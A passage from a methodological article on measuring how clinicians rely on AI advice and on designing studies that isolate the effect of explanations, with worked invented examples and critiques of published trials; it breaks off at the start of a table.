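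Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios on 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (72% to 69%). The researchers conclude that people weren't simply following the AI more often, since that would have lowered their self-reliance significantly. That conclusion is too strong, because the data are also consistent with a fall in self-reliance of about 10 points, which would roughly cancel the gain in AI reliance.

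Medical trials could report the same ratios. In the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, relative AI reliance was 48% (85 of 178). Relative self-reliance is harder to calculate because the published count of correct first answers seems to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, and those cases belong in neither ratio.

The ratios often rest on few cases. The doctor's relative self-reliance depends on six decisions, so changing one of them would move it by 17 percentage points. Neither ratio is defined for a doctor who never disagrees with the model, since both would be 0 divided by 0. The ratios are also hard to compare between doctors, because each doctor's ratios come from the cases she happened to get wrong or right at first. A specialist's few mistakes are probably on harder cases than a trainee's many, so the specialist may find it harder to recognise the right answer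 even when the model shows it.

Neither ratio counts cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ but are both wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used the ratios in a task where lay people chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue. If someone first chose a cold, the AI advised influenza and the patient had dengue, the case would be left out however the person responded. This could happen often when there are many possible diagnoses, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another can still change the treatment.

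Schemmer and colleagues also say that people rely on AI appropriately if the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Neither map would meet this standard, since 86 is below the model's 90. Beating both is a sensible goal but a poor definition of appropriate reliance, because it depends on how good the model is as well as on how the doctor treats its advice. A map that raises the doctor from 82 to 86 is still useful if her hospital won't let the model work alone.

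### Numerical estimates

Schemmer's ratios need answers that are either right or wrong, but an estimate of gestational age is nearly always somewhat wrong. One solution is to count a person as relying on the advice if their weight of advice is above a cut-off. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested ways of improving people's reliance on LLMs, tried three cut-offs on the same estimates. In one group, people relied on 91%, 80% or 47% of the good advice, depending on the cut-off, and their relative self-reliance was 15%, 39% or 68%. One of the interventions significantly improved self-reliance with one cut-off but not with the other two. Researchers who set the cut-off after seeing the data could therefore pick one that gives the result they want.

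Nicolson and colleagues avoid the cut-off by comparing the model with the clinician. Their definition has two parts:

- Relying on the model is warranted if its error is smaller than the error of the clinician's first estimate.
- The clinician relied on the model if her final estimate is closer to the model's estimate than her first one was.

A clinician's reliance is appropriate if she relied when it was warranted or didn't rely when it wasn't. She over-relied if she relied when it wasn't warranted, and under-relied if she didn't rely when it was. In the four invented cases below, the true gestational age is always 200 days.

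| Case | First estimate | Model | Final estimate | Weight of advice | Model closer than first estimate? | Moved towards model? | Type of reliance | Final error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 205 | 210 | 0.67 | Yes | Yes | Appropriate | 10 |
| B | 195 | 180 | 190 | 0.33 | No | Yes | Over-reliance | 10 |
| C | 210 | 202 | 210 | 0 | Yes | No | Under-reliance | 10 |
| D | 204 | 190 | 204 | 0 | No | No | Appropriate | 4 |

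The mean weight of advice is 0.25, reliance is appropriate in 50% of cases, and the mean final error is 8.5 days. Comparing these numbers with the results of simple rules applied to the same first estimates and advice makes them easier to interpret.

| Behaviour | Mean weight of advice | Appropriate reliance | Mean final error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician above | 0.25 | 50% | 8.5 |
| Never change | 0 | 50% | 9.75 |
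| Always adopt the model's estimate | 1 | 50% | 9.25 |
| Always move halfway to the model | 0.5 | 50% | 8.5 |
| Use whichever estimate is closer to the truth | 0.5 | 100% | 4 |

A clinician who always ignores the model gets the same 50% for appropriate reliance as one who always copies it. Weight of advice distinguishes these two, but it is 0.5 both for someone who always averages their own estimate with the model's and for someone who makes the best possible choice in every case. Mean error separates those two, but it can't distinguish averaging from what the clinician did. A study of numerical estimates should therefore report all three measures.

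Nicolson and colleagues point out that their definition does not assess whether the final estimate improved. In case D, moving halfway to the model's estimate gives 197 days and reduces the error from 4 days to 3, because the truth lies between the two estimates. The definition still counts this as over-reliance. People can often improve an estimate by averaging it with a slightly worse one, so a study that trained clinicians to avoid this kind of "over-reliance" could make them less accurate.

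The definition also counts any movement towards the model's estimate as reliance, even a change of one day. Clinicians in the study gave their first estimate at least 24 hours before they saw the model's, and few people give the same estimate twice. Some of the movement would have happened without advice, and about half of such random changes would be towards the model's estimate. A group that makes both estimates without advice would show how much movement to subtract.

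### What the clinician could have known

Every judgment of reliance so far has depended on the correct answer, which clinicians don't know when they decide. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 X-rays, and the model is right about 80 of them. The doctor can't tell from the images or the screen which 20 the model got wrong. Her best option is to follow the model every time, which makes her right in 80 cases. But her relative self-reliance will then be 0, and a researcher will count 20 cases of over-reliance.

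If she instead rejected the advice in 20 cases chosen at random, she would reject about 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. She would then be right in only 68 cases, yet her relative self-reliance would rise to 20%. Schemmer and colleagues recognise the problem. They say that if the AI's errors follow no pattern, people should follow whoever is better on average, so a perfect score on both ratios is only a theoretical goal.

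Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld distinguish *outcome-graded* from *strategy-graded* reliance, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, and strategy-graded reliance by whether the AI was more likely to be right than the human, given what the human could know at the time.

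The two approaches can disagree about the sonographer in case B, who moved towards an estimate that was worse than her own. If the model was usually much more accurate than she was, as in Nicolson's study, and nothing about this image suggested a problem, then moving towards it was sensible and she was unlucky. The approaches can also disagree in the other direction, when a radiologist accepts a finding despite an alert that the image is unlike the model's training data, and the finding turns out to be right. Under the outcome-graded approach, her reliance counts as fully warranted even though she ignored the warning.

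Outcomes are good enough for comparing two displays in a randomized study, because bad luck affects both groups about equally. They are less suitable for judging an individual clinician or estimating how much over-reliance a better display could prevent. For both tasks, researchers need to know how often the model and the clinician are each right in cases that look alike to the clinician. Measuring those rates takes many more cases, and people can reasonably disagree about which similarities the clinician should have noticed.

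### How often people follow advice, and when

Guo and colleagues turn the strategy-graded approach into a method of calculation. They start from two findings in earlier research that seem to conflict. Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little. But researchers who look at individual decisions often find that the biggest losses come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too much. Both findings can be true, because how often a person follows advice is separate from how well she chooses when to follow it.

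The method compares a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker, who sees both recommendations and knows how likely each is to be right in that kind of case. It uses the following quantities.

- The *reliance level* is how often a person goes with the AI when the two recommendations differ. It is the same as the switching rate if she always ends up with one of the two.
- The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the human or always following the AI. In the 100 cases it is 90.
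- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. If she could somehow tell who was right in every case, it would be 96.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases for it.

The distance from the benchmark to the person's score then divides into two losses:

reliance loss = benchmark − constrained benchmark

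discrimination loss = constrained benchmark − person's score

With advice alone, the doctor follows the model in 8 of the 22 disagreements. If all 8 had been cases where the model was right, her score would have risen from 80 to 88, so 88 is her constrained benchmark. She loses 8 cases (96 − 88) by following the model too rarely and 6 more (88 − 82) by following it in the wrong cases. The same calculation gives very different results for the two maps.

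| Display | Times she follows the model, of 22 | Constrained benchmark | Her score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 8 | 88 | 82 | 8 | 6 |
| Impressive map | 18 | 94 | 86 | 2 | 8 |
| Revealing map | 6 | 86 | 86 | 10 | 0 |

A doctor using the revealing map never follows the model when it is wrong. Her only mistake is not following it often enough when it is right, and telling her that the model is right in 16 of every 22 disagreements might fix that. The same information would do little for a doctor using the impressive map, who already follows the model slightly too often and needs help recognising bad advice.

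Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, here 6 cases, to compare studies of different tasks. With advice alone, the doctor's losses become 1.33 and 1. They add up to more than 1 because she did worse than she would have by always following the model.

A benchmark of 96 assumes she could know who was right in every disagreement. A fairer benchmark would use only what she could see. Suppose 6 of the 22 disagreements involve blurred X-rays and she is right about 5 of them, while the model is right about 15 of the 16 sharp ones. A doctor who knew this would follow the model on sharp images and their own judgment on blurred ones, and would be right in 94 cases. Measured against 94, her reliance loss with advice alone is 7 and her discrimination loss is 5.

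In a real study, researchers have to estimate these probabilities. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for the benchmark by treating every result as if the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen it. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and assume the decision-maker knows only how often each recommender was right in each group. With few cases, the two limits may be far apart, a serious problem for medical studies in which each doctor reads only 20 or 30 images.

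In this framework, an explanation can help real people get closer to the benchmark but can't raise it, because the ideal decision-maker already knows everything an explanation could tell her about when the model is right. For example, a radiologist who hasn't been told that the model does badly on blurred images could find out from a heat map that highlights the blur.

The calculations also work with any scoring rule, so a missed pneumothorax can count for more than an unnecessary scan. This corrects another fault of simple counts, which treat every departure from ideal behaviour as equally bad. For example, if the doctor and the model are equally likely to be right about a case, her choice of which to follow makes no difference on average.

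Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments from outside medicine, and the framework changed what the results of each seemed to mean. In an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not significantly improve their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it in the wrong cases, so explanations designed to lower people's general trust would not have addressed the main problem.

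The reanalysis of Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment, also about fake hotel reviews, found a flaw in the design. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding the participants' answers to the AI's, so no explanation could have produced a team that did much better than the AI alone. Researchers can check for this before recruiting for the main study by having a few clinicians answer the cases without help and comparing their mistakes with the model's.

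In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction from the start. Those who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, though they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Switching, weight of advice and both of Schemmer's ratios require people to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and asking them to do so can change the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure.

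The framework doesn't cover numerical estimates, because it assumes that people choose one of the two recommendations. In case A, the sonographer chose 210, which lies between the two values of 205 and 220. The framework also can't show why a person chose badly. A doctor who follows the model in the wrong cases may have misjudged the model or herself, and these errors require different remedies.

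### Current practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, mostly from 2023 to 2025, that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately.

| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
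| Switching rate | 8 |
| Accuracy when the first answer differed from the advice | 5 |
| Weight of advice | 1 |

Researchers have adopted Schemmer's ratios quickly for measures published in 2023, and 20 of the 22 studies let people answer before seeing the advice. But Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so practice across the field is probably worse. Nearly all the studies involved choosing between fixed options, which helps explain why only one used weight of advice. Few looked at how reliance changes as people get used to a system.

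The more serious gap for medicine is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or online workers, which about half of the studies acknowledged as a limitation. Someone with no medical training has few grounds for rejecting a wrong diagnosis, so their relative self-reliance may be a poor guide to a radiologist's.

Studies also use the same name for different measures. Most studies that report "over-reliance" mean something like following wrong advice, but they don't all divide by the same number. The doctor with advice alone switched from a right answer to a wrong one 3 times. Raees and Papangelis divide this by all 22 disagreements, which gives 14%. Dividing by the 6 cases where she was right and the advice was wrong, as Schemmer's approach implies, gives 50%. If over-reliance means ending up with the same answer as wrong advice, her rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Her under-reliance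 can likewise be 50%, 69% or 12%, depending on the definition.

A scheme by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which 2 of the 22 studies used, adds to the confusion by calling it "beneficial over-reliance" when someone corrects a mistake by following right advice. The scheme does sensibly separate changes that help from changes that harm. The formulas also need checking, because the review's appendix inverts the one for weight of advice, which would give an infinite score to someone who didn't change their estimate at all.

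Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing the counts behind their percentages. For a yes-or-no decision there are only eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. For the doctor with advice alone, six of them occur:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 74 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 |
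| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |

Anyone can calculate all of her percentages from these six rows, using whichever definition they prefer. For numerical estimates, researchers would have to publish the first estimate, the advice, the final estimate and the true value for every case. To estimate Guo's benchmark without hindsight, other researchers would also need to know what the clinician could see in each case, such as whether the image was blurred.

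## Designing a study that isolates the explanation

The counts in the last table show how one doctor responded to a model's advice, but not how an explanation affects that response. To measure that effect, researchers need the same counts from clinicians who got identical advice without the explanation, and many studies have no such group.

*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) tested software that predicts whether immunotherapy will control a patient's advanced lung cancer by shrinking the tumours or at least stopping their growth. Twenty physicians each judged 10 patients from the records alone, then again with the model's prediction and SHAP charts of the findings behind it. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% and their sensitivity for patients whose cancer came under control rose from 0.72 to 0.87, while their specificity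 fell slightly.

The physicians saw the prediction and the charts together, while looking at each patient for the second time, so nobody can tell which of these helped. The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because treatment controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients. A physician who predicted control for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. The tool may mostly have made the physicians more optimistic.

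When the model was wrong, lung cancer specialists followed it 72.2% of the time and the other physicians 63.6%. The charts may have made these wrong predictions more convincing or less so. Researchers could have tested this by showing some physicians the predictions without the charts.

### Arms and comparisons

Each version of the display that a study tests is called an arm. Four arms and one benchmark cover most questions about an explanation.

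| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| AI advice alone, against no AI | The effect of the advice |
| Advice with its explanation, against advice alone | The effect of adding the explanation |
| Advice with its own explanation, against advice with a faulty or empty one | The effect of the explanation's content |
| Clinicians using the AI, against the AI by itself | What the clinicians add |

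A team that can run only two arms should compare explained advice with unexplained advice. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool also needs an arm without AI, because explanations could improve a tool's results even if it still does more harm than good. Benchmarking the AI alone takes almost no extra work, since researchers already have its output for every case.

Outside medicine, studies commonly compare explained advice with unexplained advice. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most experiments used unexplained advice as their baseline and that some added a condition without AI. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, lay people used an explained AI prediction, an unexplained one or no AI to judge whether sentences from radiology reports described something abnormal.

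### Faulty and empty explanations

People sometimes respond to being given a reason, whatever the reason is. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people were more willing to let a stranger use a photocopier ahead of them if the stranger gave a reason, even an empty one. Some researchers therefore want studies to include "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but carry no useful information.

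Experiments outside medicine suggest this control is worth having. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solving chess puzzles were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, but scored higher with the useful ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises two other experiments. In one, empty explanations made people agree more with an AI. In the other, they raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. Researchers can't predict how large the effect of empty explanations will be with a new display, so they have to measure it.

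An empty explanation might say only that an X-ray "shows features consistent with pneumothorax". Researchers can also use an explanation from another case, which has the same length, layout and style as the real one and differs only in being unrelated to the case being judged. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) did this with forecasts of energy use. The method is a good one, but the experiment used language models in place of human readers, so its results are weak evidence about clinicians.

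A scrambled explanation is easier to make but may look absurd. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested scrambled explanations in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. The model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists the ten factors that most influenced the dose. For 10 cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions, and experts checked that the results were medically implausible. Eight clinicians saw the model's dose beside a faulty list, unaware of the faults. The benefit the researchers had found with proper explanations weakened and even reversed, especially among the four junior clinicians.

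The clinicians were therefore reading the lists, not just reacting to their presence. But the benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A lower score could therefore mean worse doses or only more doubt, which is a sensible response when the reasons given for a dose make no sense.

The test also compared sensible lists with absurd ones, rather than faithful lists with unfaithful ones. He and colleagues had built medical rules into their explanation method, so even the proper lists partly reflected what doctors would expect. Giving clinicians a similar patient's list would be a harder test, because that list would look reasonable but still be wrong about the model.

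### Keeping the advice the same

Clinicians should receive identical advice in the arms with and without explanations. This is easy when the explanation is a heat map added after the finding, but harder with an LLM, because asking it for reasons can change its answer.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

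- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those without AI, by 12.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and more often than those who saw only the AI's answer, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2).

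However, each format came from a different prompt, and the prompts changed GPT-4's own accuracy. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases (80%) when it reasoned step by step and in 15 (75%) when it gave a bare answer. Radiologists who copied GPT-4 every time would have scored 5 percentage points higher with the step-by-step version, even without reading the reasoning. The radiologists in the study didn't always copy it, so it is unclear how much of the 7.2 points came from GPT-4's more accurate answers.

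Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of step-by-step reasoning from the effect of GPT-4's correctness. In a regression that adjusted for whether each GPT-4 diagnosis and explanation was correct, participants' odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the bare answer. The reasoning had no significant effect when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or wrong in every format.

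They correctly point out that this restriction removes cases in which AI support made a larger difference. But in those cases the formats gave advice of different quality, so we can't attribute a difference between the groups to the explanation alone. The regression uses every case but treats all wrong diagnoses alike, although one prompt may produce wrong answers that are easier to reject. A modest benefit could also go undetected in a smaller set of cases. It therefore remains unclear whether the reasoning itself helped, especially since the difference from the bare answer was no longer significant after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics (P = 0.081).

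Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, not with the answer alone. When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time with the list, 30% with the reasoning, and 25% to 31% with the answer alone. They also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%), which would be surprising if they were checking it. However, the study had only 20 cases, so these percentages are based on a handful of GPT-4's outputs.

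The model's age also limits the results, because the experiment ran in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, and radiologists might find the remaining ones harder to spot. Spitzer and colleagues also expect the choice of prompt to affect accuracy less in future models, which would make explained and unexplained answers easier to compare.

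Researchers could have solved the problem even with GPT-4 by generating the step-by-step output once, then showing all of it to one group and only the final diagnosis to another.

### The same clinicians or different ones

Spitzer and colleagues put different radiologists in each group, so experience with one format could not affect how someone used another. But with only 23 to 30 radiologists in a group, one group may be more skilled by chance. A study needs fewer clinicians if the same ones work in every arm, because each clinician's results in one arm can be compared with their own results in the others.

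But clinicians remember what they learn from explanations. Suppose a radiologist notices that a model's heat maps keep highlighting chest drains. She will be suspicious of the model's findings in patients with drains even after the researchers switch the maps off. Her results with the model's advice alone will then be better than if she had never seen the maps, so the maps will seem less useful than they are.

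A compromise is to put each clinician in every arm but with different patients. In the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, each doctor worked under all four conditions, with different subsets of 24 patients. Doctors therefore couldn't remember a patient from another condition, but they could still carry over what they had learned about the AI.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* combines both approaches. Every participant reviewed four X-rays with arrows marking the relevant area and four without. Each participant saw only one label for the source of the advice, either an AI model or an experienced radiologist, because seeing both might have led participants to rate the advice according to their attitude to AI. The same person can work with and without arrows because arrows on one X-ray reveal little about the next. An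 explanation that teaches clinicians how the model fails should go to a separate group, because clinicians could still use what they learned on cases without the explanation.

### Order and the gap between sessions

Clinicians who judge the same cases repeatedly may improve through practice. In the main part of their study, He and colleagues asked the eight clinicians to choose doses for the same 40 cases three times, at least a week apart. The clinicians worked first without AI, then with the model's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their average error, measured against the doses chosen by a panel of specialists, fell from 1.14 units without AI to 1.01 with the model's dose and 0.89 with the explanation added.

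Error fell by almost the same amount each time, which might also have happened if the clinicians were just getting used to the cases. He and colleagues argue that the dose alone contributed little and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. But the explained dose was not significantly better than the unexplained one. Only the whole improvement, from no AI to explained AI, was significant. They acknowledge that the fixed order may have had a minor effect, but it could account for much of the apparent benefit.

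*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* also tested the explained AI last, at least two weeks after the same clinicians had judged the same images with unexplained AI. Some of the rise in trust may therefore have come from familiarity.

Researchers can have a good reason to fix the order of conditions. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays under four conditions. They always started without AI and finished with the condition in which a box marked the suspicious area, because the boxes could have influenced any later reading. However, this order also mixed the effect of the boxes with the effect of practice.

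Reversing the order of the two conditions for half of the cases means that practice helps both about equally. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 doctors each read prostate scans from 30 patients, 15 with AI and 15 without, then swapped the conditions four weeks later. A study of explanations can use the same plan to compare explained with unexplained advice.

There is no agreed length for the gap between sessions. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* found gaps of a few hours to two months and cites a recommendation of at least two weeks. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* says researchers often wait at least a month. *Bringing light to the reading room* describes a gap of more than six months, chosen because an earlier study had shown that readers recognise images they have seen recently.

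When clinicians read the same cases in both arms, a longer gap between readings helps them forget the cases but also gives them time to change how they diagnose. A month seems reasonable for ordinary X-rays. Clinicians remember rare or striking cases for much longer, so for these it is better to use different patients in each arm.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

The switching rate and several other measures of reliance require clinicians to give an answer before they see the AI's advice, but a clinician who has written down an answer may be reluctant to change it. Spitzer and colleagues cite a trial in which diagnostic suggestions made family doctors more accurate if given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if given afterwards. A study that asks for a first answer may therefore underestimate the benefit of a tool that normally gives its advice immediately.

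An explanation's effect also depends on when the clinician sees it. A heat map shown before a radiologist reads an X-ray influences where she looks, while one shown afterwards mainly influences whether she changes her answer.

The study should present the tool as hospitals will use it. If clinicians will normally see the advice before giving an answer, researchers can use the arm without AI to estimate how often clinicians get each case right on their own. This gives an average for each case but can't show whether a particular clinician changed her mind. If that matters, researchers can randomly assign half of the clinicians in each AI arm to answer before seeing the advice, then check whether the explanation's effect differs between the two groups.

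### Real advice and real mistakes

Some researchers write the advice themselves and tell participants that it comes from an AI. This gives them full control over the mistakes, but no model produced the advice, so the explanation can't be faithful or unfaithful to anything. Invented advice is good enough for choosing between two layouts, but it can't show whether a real explanation would reveal a real fault, such as a reliance on chest drains. To test that, researchers should run the model on stored cases beforehand and show participants its recorded outputs, including its mistakes.

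The number of mistakes the AI makes also matters. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot in which the mock-up gave only correct advice, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In such a study, a participant who accepts all the advice gets a perfect score, and any explanation that makes the advice more persuasive will seem to improve accuracy.

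Too many mistakes can be just as misleading. Suppose clinicians make the right decision in these shares of cases:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice is right | 86% | 90% |
| When the advice is wrong | 60% | 50% |
| Overall, if half the advice is wrong | 73% | 70% |
| Overall, if a tenth of the advice is wrong | 83.4% | 86% |

The same explanation can look harmful in a study where the model makes many mistakes and helpful in a hospital where it makes few. Researchers can correct for this by recalculating the explanation's overall effect using the model's error rate in practice.

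They can't correct for changes in behaviour. Clinicians who keep getting bad advice become suspicious and start checking everything, so the first two rows of the table would no longer describe their behaviour in practice. In the COVID-19 study by Bergomi and colleagues and the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about half of the advice was wrong, and few hospitals would keep using a model that was wrong so often. The error rate in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* was more realistic, with eight false alarms and four missed findings in 90 X-rays.

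With a realistic error rate, a study will contain few mistakes to analyze. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 20 cases will contain about one wrong output. Giving clinicians more cases is better than adding more mistakes. Researchers can also show different mistakes to different clinicians, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual patient.

The mistakes shown to participants should be as hard to spot as the model's real ones. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, five specialists scored antidepressants for each written case. The correct advice was the drug they scored highest, and the incorrect advice was the one they scored lowest. Each participant saw correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice, combined with various forms of explanation, which is an efficient way to test them all. But doctors may easily reject the worst drug on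 the list and still accept a real model's less obvious mistakes.

### Participants and working conditions

Lay people are cheaper to recruit than clinicians and suit some tasks, such as understanding their own radiology reports. They can also reveal biases that affect everyone, including clinicians. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians, whatever their attitude to AI, gave these patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them. Testing whether an explanation helps people catch a wrong diagnosis still requires clinicians.

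Unrealistic study conditions can hide clinicians' expertise. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found no significant difference in accuracy between radiographers and students, and both groups were less accurate than expected. However, participants used their own devices and could not go back to an earlier image of the same examination, which they would be able to do at work.

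Time pressure matters especially for explanations because they take time to read. Spitzer and colleagues set a minimum of 10 seconds per case but no maximum. The step-by-step outputs averaged 189 words and the bare answers 63, and the extra words take about half a minute to read at normal speed. A radiologist with a long list of patients might skip the reasoning and lose any benefit from it. Researchers should therefore give participants about as much time per case as they would have at work.

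Studies can use more realistic tasks without involving patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had to gather the facts themselves, as they would in a clinic, by questioning an AI-voiced patient and using only the tests available in primary care. The cases were deliberately difficult, though, so the results may not apply to ordinary appointments.

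The high stakes of medical practice are harder to imitate in a study. Spitzer and colleagues paid no bonus for correct answers because they wanted incentives like those in medical practice. But doctors at work have a patient who may come to harm, which gives them a much stronger reason to be careful than study participants have. A bonus would make participants try harder, perhaps harder than they do at the end of a night shift. No payment scheme fully reproduces the incentives of real care, which is one reason to test a promising explanation in live care afterwards.

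### Registering the plan

Before collecting data, researchers should publish a dated plan that names the main comparison, the main outcome and the rules for excluding participants. Spitzer and colleagues registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules. Of 156 people who consented, they excluded 42 who didn't finish, 11 who failed an attention check and 2 duplicate entries. Researchers should report exclusions separately for each arm, because a long explanation could drive away impatient clinicians and leave a more careful group in that arm.

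Researchers should also state in the plan which analysis they will use to answer the question. Spitzer and colleagues compared step-by-step reasoning with the bare answer in several defensible ways, and only some of the results were significant. Readers can interpret mixed results like these more easily if they know which analysis the researchers chose in advance.

### A design for a heat map

Suppose a hospital has software that flags pneumothorax on a chest X-ray as soon as the image opens. Its developers claim that adding a heat map helps radiologists reject false findings without rejecting more correct ones. The model partly relies on chest drains, so it often wrongly flags a pneumothorax when the lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place.

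The researchers run the model on stored X-rays from patients with a suspected pneumothorax, and experts use later scans and records to determine which patients had one. Each radiologist reads 100 X-rays. The model flags a pneumothorax on 40 of them, correctly on 32 and falsely on 8, and misses one on 2 of the other 60. It is therefore correct on 90 of the 100, the same accuracy it has in the hospital. Different radiologists see different false findings, drawn from a large pool of the model's real mistakes.

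The researchers randomly assign radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist stays in one group, because anyone who had learned about the drains from the maps would still remember this after switching.

- **No AI.** Radiologists read the X-rays without help, which shows how many mistakes they make on their own.
- **Finding only.** The software displays its finding without a map.
- **Finding with its own map.** The finding is identical, and the map shows which areas influenced it.
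- **Finding with a borrowed map.** The finding is again identical, but the map comes from another patient's X-ray, on which the model responded to a different area.

All the radiologists first read 20 other X-rays without AI, so the researchers can adjust for chance differences in skill. The three groups with AI learn how accurate the model is, as they would in the hospital. They don't give an answer before seeing the model's finding, because the software normally shows it at once. All the radiologists work on hospital monitors at the pace of a normal list. The researchers tell them about the borrowed maps afterwards.

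The registered main outcome is the number of false findings that radiologists reject when they see the real map, compared with when they see only the finding. Under the plan, the map fails if it reduces the number of correct findings they accept, out of 32, by more than one on average. The size of the groups depends on how much radiologists differ from one another. The invented averages below show how the researchers could interpret the results.

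| Group | Pneumothorax diagnosed where the model correctly reports one (of 32) | False findings rejected (of 8) | Pneumothorax diagnosed where the model misses it (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 26 | 7 | 1 |
| Finding only | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Finding with its own map | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Finding with a borrowed map | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| AI by itself | 32 | 0 | 0 |

Radiologists reject two more false findings with the real map than with no map, and they accept just as many correct ones. The borrowed map leads them to accept one more correct finding and one more false one, so the mere presence of a map makes the software more persuasive. The real map's content more than offsets this, since radiologists reject three more false findings with it than with the borrowed map.

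Radiologists with the real map diagnose four more cases of pneumothorax than radiologists without AI, and make one more false diagnosis. The AI alone would find 32 cases, compared with 31 for radiologists with the real map, but would make eight false diagnoses instead of two.

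## Analysing results and differences between clinicians

The averages for the pneumothorax heat map were invented, so chance played no part in them and they were easy to interpret. A real study's averages would have been different with other clinicians or cases, and some clinicians can get worse even when the average improves. The gestational age study by Nicolson and colleagues is a good example to work through because it compares explained with unexplained advice and reports how each clinician's results changed.

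### Three readings of the same images

Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the fetus, for example around the head, and comparing the result with a growth chart. In this study, ten clinicians had to judge it from the appearance of the head alone, which nobody is trained to do. They assessed the same 65 images in three stages, at least 24 hours apart. They worked alone in stage 1 and saw the model's estimate in stage 2. In stage 3, they saw the same estimate with a "this looks like that" explanation, which matched parts of the image to parts of training images and marked them with heat maps.

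| Measure | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
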